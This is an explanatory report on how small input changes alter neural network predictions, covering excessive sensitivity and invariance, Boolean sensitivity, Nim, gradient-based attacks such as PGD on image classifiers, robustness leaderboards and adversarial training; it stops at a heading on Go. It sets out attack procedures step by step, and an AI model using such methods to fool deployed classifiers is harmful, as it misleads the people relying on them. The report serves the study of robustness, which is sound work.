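# How small input changes alter neural network predictions in images, games and other tasks

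## What it means for a prediction to be sensitive

A neural network is a computer program that uses many numerical weights to turn an input, such as a photograph or a board position, into an output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large collection of examples, and the network then makes predictions for new inputs. A *perturbation* is a small change to one input. Some perturbations change the network's prediction when the right answer stays the same, while others change the right answer but not the prediction. Researchers have studied such errors since about 2013, at first mostly in image classification.

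The size of a perturbation settles very little by itself. Take a photograph of a cat and alter a few pixels: it is still a photograph of a cat, and a good classifier should go on predicting "cat". Now take Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing counters from heaps. A player may remove any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With two heaps of four, the player to move loses against a competent opponent, because the opponent can copy every move in the other heap and so takes the last counter. Remove a single counter, leaving heaps of four and three with the same player to move, and the position is won. That player takes one counter from the larger heap and becomes the one who copies. (The rule for any number of heaps works on the binary digits of the heap sizes.)

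The *true answer* is the correct output for an input. *Sensitivity* is how much, or how often, an output changes under small perturbations. The true answer and the network's prediction can differ in sensitivity. The true answer for the cat photograph has almost no sensitivity. The true answer for the two equal heaps has the highest possible sensitivity, because removing any one counter reverses the result.

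### Two kinds of error

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) described image classifiers as both too sensitive to changes that are irrelevant to the task and too invariant to changes that matter. Excessive sensitivity means that the prediction changes although the true answer does not, while excessive invariance means that the prediction stays the same although the true answer changes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) give an example of excessive invariance in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and some networks still predicted "3".

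Suppose the network is right about the original input. Four things can then happen:

| | Prediction changes | Prediction stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **True answer stays the same** | Excessive sensitivity | Correct |
| **True answer changes** | Correct, if the new prediction is the right one | Excessive invariance |

A network that outputs "cat" for every image scores perfectly on altered photographs of cats, because no perturbation can change its prediction. But it also labels every dog a cat. A low rate of excessive sensitivity is therefore a good sign only if there is also evidence that the prediction changes when it should.

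Excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance both describe pairs of inputs. Suppose a network classifies an image of a 5 as a 3. The error is excessive sensitivity relative to a similar 5 that the network classifies correctly, and excessive invariance relative to a nearby 3. Jacobsen and colleagues state formally that the two errors differ in their reference input. Because the label depends on that reference, Tramèr and colleagues count only perturbations below a fixed size. Without a limit, any 8 misclassified as a 3 would be an invariance error relative to every 3 in the collection, and the term would add nothing to the ordinary error rate.

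### Counting sensitivity on strings of bits

For images, "small change" needs a good deal of interpretation. Strings of ones and zeros are simpler, because the smallest possible change is to flip one bit. A Boolean function takes a string of n bits and returns one of two values. Its sensitivity at an input x is the number of bits whose flip changes the output:

s(f, x) = the number of positions i for which f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped)

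In *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, O'Donnell and Tan (2012) call an input bit pivotal if flipping it changes the output, by analogy with a voter whose single vote decides an election. The sensitivity s(f, x) is the number of pivotal bits in the input x, and its mean over all 2ⁿ inputs of length n is the *average sensitivity* of f. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) divide the average sensitivity by n to compare strings of different lengths. The result is the probability that flipping a random bit of a random input changes the output.

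A constant function of five bits returns the same value for all 32 inputs, so its sensitivity is 0 everywhere. *Parity* is whether the number of ones is odd or even. Flipping any bit changes that number by one and therefore changes the parity, so the sensitivity is 5 at every input, the highest value possible.

Majority, which returns whichever bit value is more common, falls in between. If at least four of the five bits agree, no single flip can change the result, so the sensitivity is 0. If the split is three to two, flipping any of the three bits in the majority changes the result, so the sensitivity is 3. Twenty of the 32 inputs have a three-to-two split, so the average sensitivity is 20 × 3 / 32 = 1.875. O'Donnell and Tan's formula gives the same average by treating the bits as votes. Each voter is pivotal when the other four split evenly, which happens in 6 of 16 cases, and 5 × 6/16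 = 1.875.

| Function on five bits | Lowest sensitivity | Highest sensitivity | Average | Average divided by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority | 0 | 3 | 1.875 | 0.375 |
| Parity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The gap widens with length. Majority's average sensitivity grows roughly as √(2n/π), which comes to about 8 for 101 bits. Parity's is 101.

If the true answer is parity but a network has learned majority, the network is right on 22 of the 32 inputs, or 69%. However, its average sensitivity is only 1.875, while parity's is 5. Whenever the two functions respond differently to a single flip, the network's error is excessive invariance, because every flip changes parity. This matters in practice because networks tend towards functions of low sensitivity, as Bhattamishra and colleagues found for two common designs.

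Parity also appears in Nim. When every heap holds one counter, the players have no real choices, and the player to move wins exactly when the number of heaps is odd. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, use a similar board, with one heap of two counters and a long row of single counters. The winning first move is easy to memorise, but judging an arbitrary later position requires knowing whether the row has an odd or even number of counters.

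*Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions* (2009) distinguishes average sensitivity, which concerns flipping one bit at a time, from *noise sensitivity*, which measures how an output changes when a random set of bits flips at once. For example, flipping one bit of a string always changes its parity, and flipping a second bit always restores it.

### Random and worst-case perturbations

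Average sensitivity treats all flips alike. For a photograph, the effect of a perturbation depends heavily on whether it was picked at random or found by searching for a harmful one. An *adversarial example* is a perturbed input found by searching for one that the network gets wrong.

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a separate network for each pair of classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network for aeroplanes and cats labelled 95.20% of its test images correctly. For each of those images, they computed the gradient, the direction in which changes to the pixels raise the network's error fastest, and moved the image along it in small steps up to a fixed limit. This flipped the prediction for 86.08% of the images.

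For each image that had flipped, they then tried 2,000 random perturbations of the same overall length as the smallest successful one. Only one of the roughly 1,640 images (0.06%) flipped under any of them. Across the pairs of classes, even random perturbations five times as long typically flipped fewer than 5% of the images.

Searched perturbations change predictions more easily than random ones of the same size, mostly because of geometry. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and in a space with that many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction chosen beforehand. Typically only about 1/√3,072 of a random perturbation's length, or 2%, points towards the nearest place where the prediction changes, while a searched perturbation points entirely in that direction. Sutton and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified problem in which a flat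 boundary separates two overlapping balls of data. As the number of dimensions grows, the chance that a random perturbation flips the prediction shrinks exponentially, but a searched one can still flip it for almost every data point. Testing with random noise can therefore make an unstable network look stable.

There are two corresponding kinds of accuracy. *Average accuracy* is the share of unchanged test inputs that the network gets right. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it still gets right for every input in the *perturbation set*, which contains all the changed versions that a study counts as close to the original. The set might allow a slight change to every pixel, any change to a few pixels, or one extra stone on a Go board. For the aeroplane and cat network, average accuracy is 95.20%, and robust accuracy is at most 95.20% × (1 − 0.8608), or about 13%.

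A successful search proves that a harmful perturbation exists, but a failed search may have missed one, so attacks give only an upper bound on robustness. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares attacks that may change only a few pixels. On networks trained to withstand such changes, one attack left 75–84% of images unbroken, while another, Sparse-RS, left 35–61%. Running only the weaker attack would have made the networks look far more robust. The usual evaluation therefore runs three attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Sparse-RS proposes changes at random but keeps those that harm the prediction, so it is a search, unlike a test that adds noise once.

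*Adversarial training* puts the search inside the training procedure. For each training example, the procedure looks through the perturbation set for a changed input on which the current network errs, or comes closest to erring. It then adjusts the weights to give the original label on that changed input. The next round searches again, because the adjusted network has different weak points. In symbols, the aim is to lower the robust error:

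robust error = the average over examples (x, y) of max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of [f(x + Δ) ≠ y]

The bracket is 1 if the network is wrong and 0 otherwise, Δ is the perturbation, and ε is the largest size allowed. Random noise is a poor substitute for the search. When Sutton and colleagues added noise to the training images, the networks stayed about as easy to fool, and large amounts of noise made them less accurate.

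However, the formula applies the original input's label y to every perturbed input, which assumes that no perturbation changes the correct label. If the perturbation set includes a change that turns a 3 into a 5, adversarial training rewards the network for calling the 5 a "3". Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks on handwritten digits with increasing limits ε. Networks trained with larger limits agreed with people less often about digits whose correct label had changed.

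### How a study can know the true answer

Identifying which kind of error a network has made requires the true answer for the perturbed input, which may differ from the original label. For images, the obvious source is human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues showed digits to 40 people and accepted a new label when at least 70% of them agreed on it. All the evaluators agreed on the label for 98 of 100 unmodified digits. When a program had altered about 26 pixels per successful image, people settled on a new label for 55 of 100 digits and kept the old one for 34. They reached no agreement on some of the others.

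Tramèr and colleagues used those human labels to test a network that another team had built with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of test digits, changing each pixel's brightness by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, provably could not alter the network's correct prediction. On 100 digits that a program had modified within that limit, the predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time and the human labels 63% of the time. On 50 digits modified by hand, they matched the human labels only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed only that the prediction would stay the same, and some changes within the limit altered which digit the image showed.

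Proof can also supply the true answer. The copying argument settles Nim positions with two equal heaps, and a short calculation settles any other, without a panel of judges or a threshold of agreement. Zhou and Riis could therefore check a network's evaluation of all 3,840 positions that can arise from their five-heap starting board. This is the cleanest method available, but it works only where mathematicians have a solution or a computer can verify one.

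Go has no such solution, and the best programs play better than any human judge. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) therefore use a program stronger than the one being tested, called the examiner. They add one or two stones to a position and treat the new position as equivalent if the same player is to move and the examiner's estimate of the chance of winning barely changes. Each added stone must also be "meaningless", meaning that playing it is worth no more than passing. This second requirement lets a human player check the equivalence afterwards.

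A stronger program can still be wrong, and it may be wrong for the same reason as the program under test, since both rely on similar networks. To reduce this risk, Lan and colleagues make the stronger program consider the move that was best before the stones were added, and they keep the higher of the two resulting estimates. Some risk remains, so a "true answer" in Go is still an estimate, though a very good one.

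### Policy networks, value networks and tree search

The examiner is stronger mainly because it looks further ahead. AlphaZero, a system from DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Programs in its style combine a neural network with a search. The *policy network* assigns a probability to each legal move in a position, and the *value network* estimates who will win from that position. They are often two outputs of a single network.

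*Tree search* uses both to look ahead through possible moves. Each round, or simulation, starts at the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position that it has not yet examined. At every step it picks the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value found so far after that move, and P is the policy network's probability for the move, which helps narrow the search. N counts all visits to the position, n counts the visits to this move, and c is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. The value network estimates the value of the new position, so the search doesn't have to play the game out to the end. The search then uses this estimate to update Q for the moves that led there. After a fixed number of simulations, the program plays the move with the most visits. In training, the visit counts serve as targets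 for the policy network, and the results of finished games serve as targets for the value network.

Search can correct a policy network's poor first choice. Zhou and Riis describe a chess position in which White can force checkmate in two moves by sacrificing the queen. The policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, gave the sacrifice a probability of 16% and a tempting knight move 61%. But the value network rated the sacrifice much higher. The search switched to it after examining 11 positions and found the checkmate after 15.

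Search can correct the error only if it visits the good move. If P is tiny for that move, the second term of its score stays small and the search mostly simulates other moves. Lan and colleagues show a Go position in which the program KataGo had not found the right move after 50 simulations because the policy network had given it too low a probability. A perturbation can therefore change the move that the program plays just by lowering one number in the policy output. More simulations make this less likely, and an unlimited search would find the best move whatever the networks predicted. Results for a policy network alone, a value network alone, and a program with 50 or 800 simulations therefore measure different things.

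## Image classification: changes people cannot see

The 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph are the three colour values of each of its 32 × 32 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who starts from an image x of class y wants a perturbation Δ, within the limit ε, that makes the network's prediction f wrong:

f(x + Δ) ≠ y and ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε

Two measures of the size ‖Δ‖ are common. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The L2 norm is the ordinary length of Δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR-10 the usual L∞ limit is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit lets each value change by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual limit is 4/255.

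The usual L2 limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which rules out some changes that an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows. For example, moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 produces an L2 length of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. But the L2 limit also lets an attacker shift one colour value by half its range if the other values stay the same, which the L∞ limit rules out.

### Finding a perturbation with gradients

Training calculates how the network's error, or loss, would change if each weight changed slightly, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates how the loss would change if each colour value in the image changed slightly. The resulting 3,072 slopes, one for each colour value, make up the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.

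The standard attack is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, sets out a typical version for an L∞ limit:

1. Shift every value of the original image by a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α, upwards if its slope is positive and downwards if it is negative.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than ε from the original or outside the range 0 to 1.
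5. Return to step 2, and stop after 20 rounds.

As a formula, with "clip" for the pulling back:

next x = clip(x + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x))

Durgule sets α to ε/4, so a value needs four steps in the same direction to get from the original to the limit. To measure robustness, Durgule runs the attack from three random starts and counts the worst result for each image.

Step 3 does not depend on how steep each slope is. Under an L∞ limit, every colour value has its own allowance, so changing one value less does not allow larger changes to the others. Under an L2 limit, the values share one allowance, so the attacker does better to follow the gradient itself and make larger changes where the slope is steeper.

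PGD needs informative gradients to find harmful perturbations. Some proposed defences hide the gradients without removing the perturbations, a failure known as gradient masking. The network then looks robust because PGD fails, but a different kind of search can still find the perturbations.

### The linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues documented adversarial examples systematically in 2013. They found that changes made to fool one network often fooled others with a different design or different training data. Durgule notes that this suggested a general property of such networks. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples arise because networks behave almost linearly in spaces with very many dimensions, so many tiny changes can add up.

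A single linear score is enough to see the effect. Give each of the 3,072 colour values a weight of +1 or −1, add up the weighted values, and predict "cat" if the sum is positive. Now move every value by 8/255. If each value moves in the direction of its weight, all the contributions have the same sign, and the score changes by

3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 96

If the directions are random, most of the contributions cancel. The typical change is then

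√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.7

For scale, suppose that half the weights are positive and that the colour values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The score then averages 0 and typically lies about 16 from it, since each value has a variance of 1/12 and 3,072/12 = 16². A change of 96 overwhelms that, while a change of 1.7 rarely matters. In fact, an attacker can cancel a score of 16 by moving every value only 1.3 levels out of 255. (Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are far from independent, so the 16 is only a rough guide.)

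The gap between the aligned and random changes widens with image size, because the aligned change grows in proportion to the number of values and the random change grows only with the square root of that number. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If each value shifts by 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 limit, the aligned change is about 2,360 and the random change is about 6.

If a network were linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere, and a single step of size ε would be the best possible attack. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that step, the fast gradient sign method. But PGD, which repeats smaller steps and which Madry and colleagues later made standard, is considerably stronger. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) take this as evidence against the linear theory, because repeated steps would gain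 nothing on a linear function. They also cite Tanay and Griffin, who argued in 2016 that the boundary between classes can tilt along directions in which natural images hardly vary, until it passes close to the data.

Linearity alone doesn't make a classifier fragile. A linear score that depends on a single colour value changes by at most 8/255. The example above is fragile because it spreads its weights over thousands of values, and whether a good classifier has to spread its weights this way depends on the images.

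### How robust the best networks are

RobustBench is a public leaderboard for robust classifiers. It tests each network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, some of which do not need the network's gradients. It also accepts attacks that other people design for a particular network, and it lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. For example, one network's robust accuracy fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% when testers added perturbations made for a related network.

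In the table below, the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of photographs as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. The figures for the standard ImageNet network come from Salvatore and colleagues. Those for the most robust ImageNet network come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 robust networks with ordinary ones.

| Images and L∞ limit | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
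|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| | Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| | Leading entry, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Leading entry, 2023 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Standard training | 76.52% | 0% |
| | Most robust, 2024 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Standard networks lose all their accuracy when attacks alter images within a limit that people hardly notice. Adversarial training, helped by bigger networks and more data, has recovered much of that accuracy. The leading CIFAR-10 network used 300 million synthetic images. Attacks still make it misclassify about one in five of the images it otherwise classifies correctly, and the proportion is about the same for the best ImageNet network.

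These are somewhat old records. Bunzel notes that the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

This report has less evidence on models that handle both images and text. CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021, scores how well an image matches a written description, and can classify an image by choosing the best-matching description. Fort showed that year that adversarial examples fool it too. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a way to tune an image-and-text model against attacks, using 16 training images per class. The tuned model reached 68.93% robust accuracy at 4/255 on OxfordPets, a set of photographs of cat and dog breeds. That is good for a model trained with perturbations of only 1/255, but the task is narrow. Neither result comes from the large commercial models that answer open questions about pictures.

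### How far a class extends through image space

The linear explanation concerns the neighbourhood of one image. Salvatore and colleagues look instead at the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call the network's *perceptual manifold* for that class:

manifold for class c = all images x for which p(c | x) > 0.9

One proposed explanation for adversarial examples is that the images a network assigns to a given class, such as "cat", are spread through so much of image space that any photograph lies close to some of them. On this view, a small change to a photograph of a dog can turn it into an image that the network labels "cat".

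To draw a sample from the set, the researchers start with a noise image whose colour values are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. They follow the gradient that raises log p(c | x), reset any value that leaves the range, and stop once p(c | x) passes 0.9. The procedure resembles PGD, but it targets a chosen class and can change the image by any amount. After collecting up to a million samples, they estimate the set's dimension in two ways.

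The *participation ratio* measures how evenly the samples spread over different directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along perpendicular directions (the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix), then

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The ratio is k when k directions have equal variance and the rest have none. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2, which is less than 3 because one direction has most of the variance.

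The *two-nearest-neighbours* method estimates the dimension of a set from the ratio of each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to the nearest. In a set of dimension d, this ratio is greater than μ for a fraction μ⁻ᵈ of the samples. The second neighbour is at least 10% further away than the first for about 15% of samples in 20 dimensions, and for practically none in 500. In high dimensions, the method needs more samples than can be obtained and its estimates are too low, so large estimates are lower bounds.

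| Set of images | Values per image | Participation ratio | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network, one class | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks, one class | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | 150,528 | about 20 | – |
| Standard ImageNet network, one class | 150,528 | over 130,000 | – |
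| CLIP, one description | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

A simple model explains why a high dimension would bring the set close to every image. If two images are independent noise, the squared difference between them averages 1/6 per colour value, so their squared distance over 3,072 values averages 3,072/6 = 512. If a flat, filled ellipsoid of dimension d replaces one of the images, choosing its closest point to the other image removes the difference along d directions, provided that the ellipsoid extends far enough. The remaining squared distance is about (3,072 − d)/6, which is 509 for d = 20 and 2 for d = 3,060. Real ellipsoids have a limited extent, which adds a second term, and in the simulations the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50.

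The model correctly predicts the direction of the effect, but not its size. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times as long as the longest perturbation the 8/255 limit allows.

The main test used 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. As predicted, more robust networks had manifolds of lower dimension, and the samples had to travel further from their noisy starting points to reach them. The same two patterns appeared on ImageNet. For most networks, the samples still looked like noise to a person. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, participation ratios (a measure of dimension) ranged from about 1,400 for dogs to 3,000 for frogs, and none of the samples was recognisable. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the samples for horse, dog and deer looked like those animals, with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

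This is a correlation among existing networks. Nobody lowered the dimension to test whether this made a network more robust, and adversarial training could well cause both the lower dimension and the greater robustness.

### Does starting from noise inflate the estimate?

For standard networks, it probably does. Salvatore and colleagues found that the distance from a noise image to the manifold falls towards zero for the networks with the highest dimensions. The search stops on arrival, so the samples from these networks are barely altered noise, and noise fills every dimension by construction. A million images of pure noise, with no network involved, would have a participation ratio of about

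3,072 / (1 + 3,072/1,000,000) ≈ 3,063

The measured value of 3,060 is almost exactly what the starting points alone would give. It falls slightly short of 3,072 because the sample is finite.

The term "dimension" is also problematic here. If a network is more than 90% confident about an image, it is also more than 90% confident about every sufficiently similar image, because its output varies continuously. Strictly speaking, every network's manifold therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, however robust the network is. The participation ratio describes how widely a particular set of samples spreads, which depends on the sampling method.

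Salvatore and colleagues also searched for the class "truck" starting from photographs of other things. The distances were slightly shorter than those from noise and closely tracked them across networks, which supports using noise to measure distance. But they compared only the distances. With a standard network, samples that began as photographs would have stayed close to the originals, and their participation ratio would presumably have been far below 3,060.

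The CLIP experiment supports the same conclusion. A description made of random letters gave the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom", so the dimension depends little on the bedroom description. The experiment also required samples to reach a match score of 0.6. Real photographs reach about 0.3 for simple descriptions, so the sampled set leaves out nearly every real photograph of a bedroom.

The figures for natural images describe collections of photographs, but people would also recognise a cat in a drawing or in a photograph with some noise added. The set of images that people confidently call "cat" is therefore larger than the set used for comparison.

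The estimates for the most robust networks depend less on the choice of starting point. Their samples moved a squared distance of about 600, more than the 512 that separates two unrelated noise images, so little of the original noise can remain. The error could even go the other way if many searches end in similar patterns. But the two predictions tested on the 18 networks are not independent, because a search that hardly moves keeps the dimension of the noise, while one that moves far can lose it. The distances are firmer evidence. They show that a standard network will confidently label almost any noise image "cat" after a tiny change, while a robust one needs a large change.

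### A theorem about untrained networks

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that the sensitivity is there before any training. They consider convolutional networks, a common design for images that applies the same weights at every position, with random weights and two classes. For a given image, a single gradient step flips the prediction with a probability of at least 95%. Provided that most values in the image are not close to zero, the L2 length of the step is of the order of

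‖x‖ / √d

where d is the number of input values. This quantity is the typical size of one value in the image. A perturbation of the whole image therefore needs to be only about as long as a substantial change to one colour value, however large the image is.

The linear example gives a distance of the same order of magnitude. Dividing its score of 16 by the length of the weight vector, √3,072, gives an L2 distance of 0.29 to the decision boundary. No attack on a random linear classifier can succeed with a much smaller change, so the bound for convolutional networks is essentially the smallest possible.

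The proof amounts to showing that the random network is almost linear over the short distance that matters. The network predicts one class if its output is positive and the other if it is negative. With high probability, three things hold for some constants a and C:

- the output at the original image is no larger than a, in either direction;
- the length of the gradient there is at least C;
- within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by no more than C/3.

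The gradient therefore keeps a length of at least 2C/3 throughout that region. Following it for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, and so the sign flips. (Some further work shows that one straight step is enough.)

The theorem requires a fixed number of layers whose widths do not grow too much from one to the next. It also requires smooth activation functions, which excludes the very common ReLU. Because a random network is no more accurate than chance, the result concerns sensitivity rather than error.

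Both papers attribute the harmful perturbations to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. The theorem involves no training data, which implies that networks can be fragile without any flaw in their data. The comparison of 18 networks shows that training still has a large effect. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy is zero after standard training but above 70% after the best adversarial training, so high dimension alone doesn't make small perturbations harmful to every network.

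### Edits that change the object but not the prediction

An attacker can also keep the network's output fixed and change what the image shows. Jacobsen and colleagues did this with an invertible network, which converts an image into an equally long list of numbers from which it can recover the image exactly. The classifier uses only the first 1,000 numbers, which determine the probabilities of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The researchers combined the first 1,000 numbers of one image with the remaining numbers of another, then ran the network backwards to produce a new image with the same class probabilities as the first.

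Pictures made from two images looked like the second image, but an invertible network gave them exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. The network was otherwise an ordinary classifier, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18, a standard network. A gradient search found pictures with a similar effect on ResNet-152, which is not invertible.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy, the usual training objective, which rewards a network for predicting the label but does not require it to use every feature that bears on the label. Once a few features suffice for the training images, the others can change without affecting the prediction. The researchers propose training a second classifier to predict the class from the numbers the main network ignores, and training the main network to make this impossible. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how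 the images change, the numbers used for the prediction then carry all the available information about the class.

These edits replace the whole picture, so they are not evidence about small perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues limited how much they altered their digits. For each handwritten digit, their program looked for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then copied over differences between the two images. In the version that limits the number of altered pixels, it grouped the differences into clusters and tried applying only some of them, so it could turn an 8 into a 3 by removing a stroke or two.

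A program altered 100 digits by at most 0.3 per pixel, which changed people's labels for 21 of them. On those 21, a network with no defence agreed with people's new labels 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained for that limit never did. At a limit of 0.4, people's labels changed for 37 of 100 digits. The undefended network agreed with people on 51% of those, while a defended network called Binary-ABS agreed on only 8%, although its robust accuracy at that limit was supposedly 60%. The samples are small, but every defended network did worse than the undefended one.

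### Why a single limit fails

Tramèr and colleagues use ε*(x) for the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the correct class of an image x. If adversarial training allows perturbations up to a limit ε above ε*(x), it penalises the network for recognising the change. If ε is smaller, the training does not cover perturbations larger than ε, including many that should not change the prediction.

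No choice of ε allows every harmless change while excluding every change to what the image shows, because the harmless change is often the larger one. Altering twenty pixels can turn a 3 into a 5, but moving the whole 3 sideways by one pixel usually alters more pixels and leaves it a 3. Tramèr and colleagues also replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, an edit with an L2 size of 19. Random noise of the same size left the goldfinch plainly visible, so a limit that includes the noise also includes the pineapple. This will happen in any collection with small objects, since covering one takes only a small perturbation.

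A better measure of size would solve the problem, but finding a perfect one is as hard as classification. If a measure always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one could label any new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

The limits currently used on photographs are much smaller than 0.3, so the danger there is less clear. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a change of 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet limit, was enough to make a cat look like a shower-curtain print. On CIFAR-10, perturbations of 32/255, also four times the usual limit, can move an image from one class towards another. But keeping the limit well below the size that can change an image's class may not be enough. On handwritten digits, even networks trained with limits under 0.1 made more invariance errors than undefended ones.

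Adding rotated and shifted digits to adversarial training made the network agree with people somewhat more often, because it had to treat these larger changes as harmless. When training allowed large adversarial changes, the network still did worse than one with no defence.

A limit around each training image also leaves a network's behaviour on most possible images unconstrained. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested how robust networks classify such images. They took four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, with robust accuracies from 42.2% to 62.3%, and used an image generator to search for pictures on which two of them disagreed. One network might confidently favour "lion" and the other "race car". For each of 1,008 such pictures, ten people chose between the two classes.

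The four networks agreed with the people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. People's choices were far from random, since the majority choice of the other nine people matched an individual's answer at least 85% of the time. The average over the four networks had to be 50%, because whenever two networks disagree about a two-way choice, exactly one of them agrees with any given person. The experiment could have shown that one network was much closer to people than the others, but it did not.

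A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the networks with higher robust accuracy in this group agreed with people more often.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

Robust networks usually classify unchanged images less well. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that some loss is unavoidable, and a small calculation shows how that could be. Suppose that 10,000 measurements each lean towards the correct class by 0.02, with random variation of size 1. A single measurement is almost worthless. Their sum leans the right way by 200 with a variation of 100, and it is right about 98% of the time. But an attacker who can move every measurement by 0.04 reverses the lean, and the sum is then right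 about 2% of the time. A classifier can ignore the measurements and be safe from this attack, but it gives up whatever accuracy they provided. (Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real networks rely on such fragile but useful features.)

Bunzel measured how much accuracy robust networks lose by comparing them with standard networks of the same design. Where an exact match existed, the average loss was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Against the best standard networks of any design, the losses were 12.0, 29.5 and 17.9 points. The first comparison is more informative because the second also reflects differences in design and training data. However, the standard networks' accuracies in the first comparison come from other people's publications, with varying training recipes.

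The loss of clean accuracy in robust networks has been shrinking. Robust ImageNet networks from 2019 averaged 62.6% clean accuracy, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%. Critics of the supposed trade-off between accuracy and robustness also point to better methods. Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that the two are compatible under a proper definition of robustness. Their best CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard, with 89.01% clean and 63.35% robust accuracy, is still noticeably less accurate on clean images than non-robust networks.

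The strongest counterexamples to the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy combine a standard network with a robust one. On CIFAR-10, according to RobustBench, one such combination has 95.19% clean accuracy, slightly more than the leaderboard's standard network, and 69.71% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a similar combination has 83.08% clean accuracy and 41.80% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is almost eight points higher than the leading entry's, and its robust accuracy is less than one point lower. At least part of the usual loss of clean accuracy therefore comes from the training methods. The CIFAR-100 combination is still well below the best standard accuracy of 96.08%, so it remains unclear whether the rest of the loss is avoidable.

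Even a network with no loss in accuracy might have learned the wrong thing. Tramèr and colleagues point out that in the standard collection of handwritten digits, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and it remains useful under changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. A network that relies on this clue can score well on both clean and robust accuracy, because both compare its predictions with the original labels. But the number of bright pixels doesn't define an 8, so the network will be wrong when someone turns an 8 into another digit by erasing a stroke. This problem arises when the allowed changes include some that alter the true answer. It need not arise in combinatorial problems where a proof shows which changes preserve the answer.

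## Go: stones that should not matter

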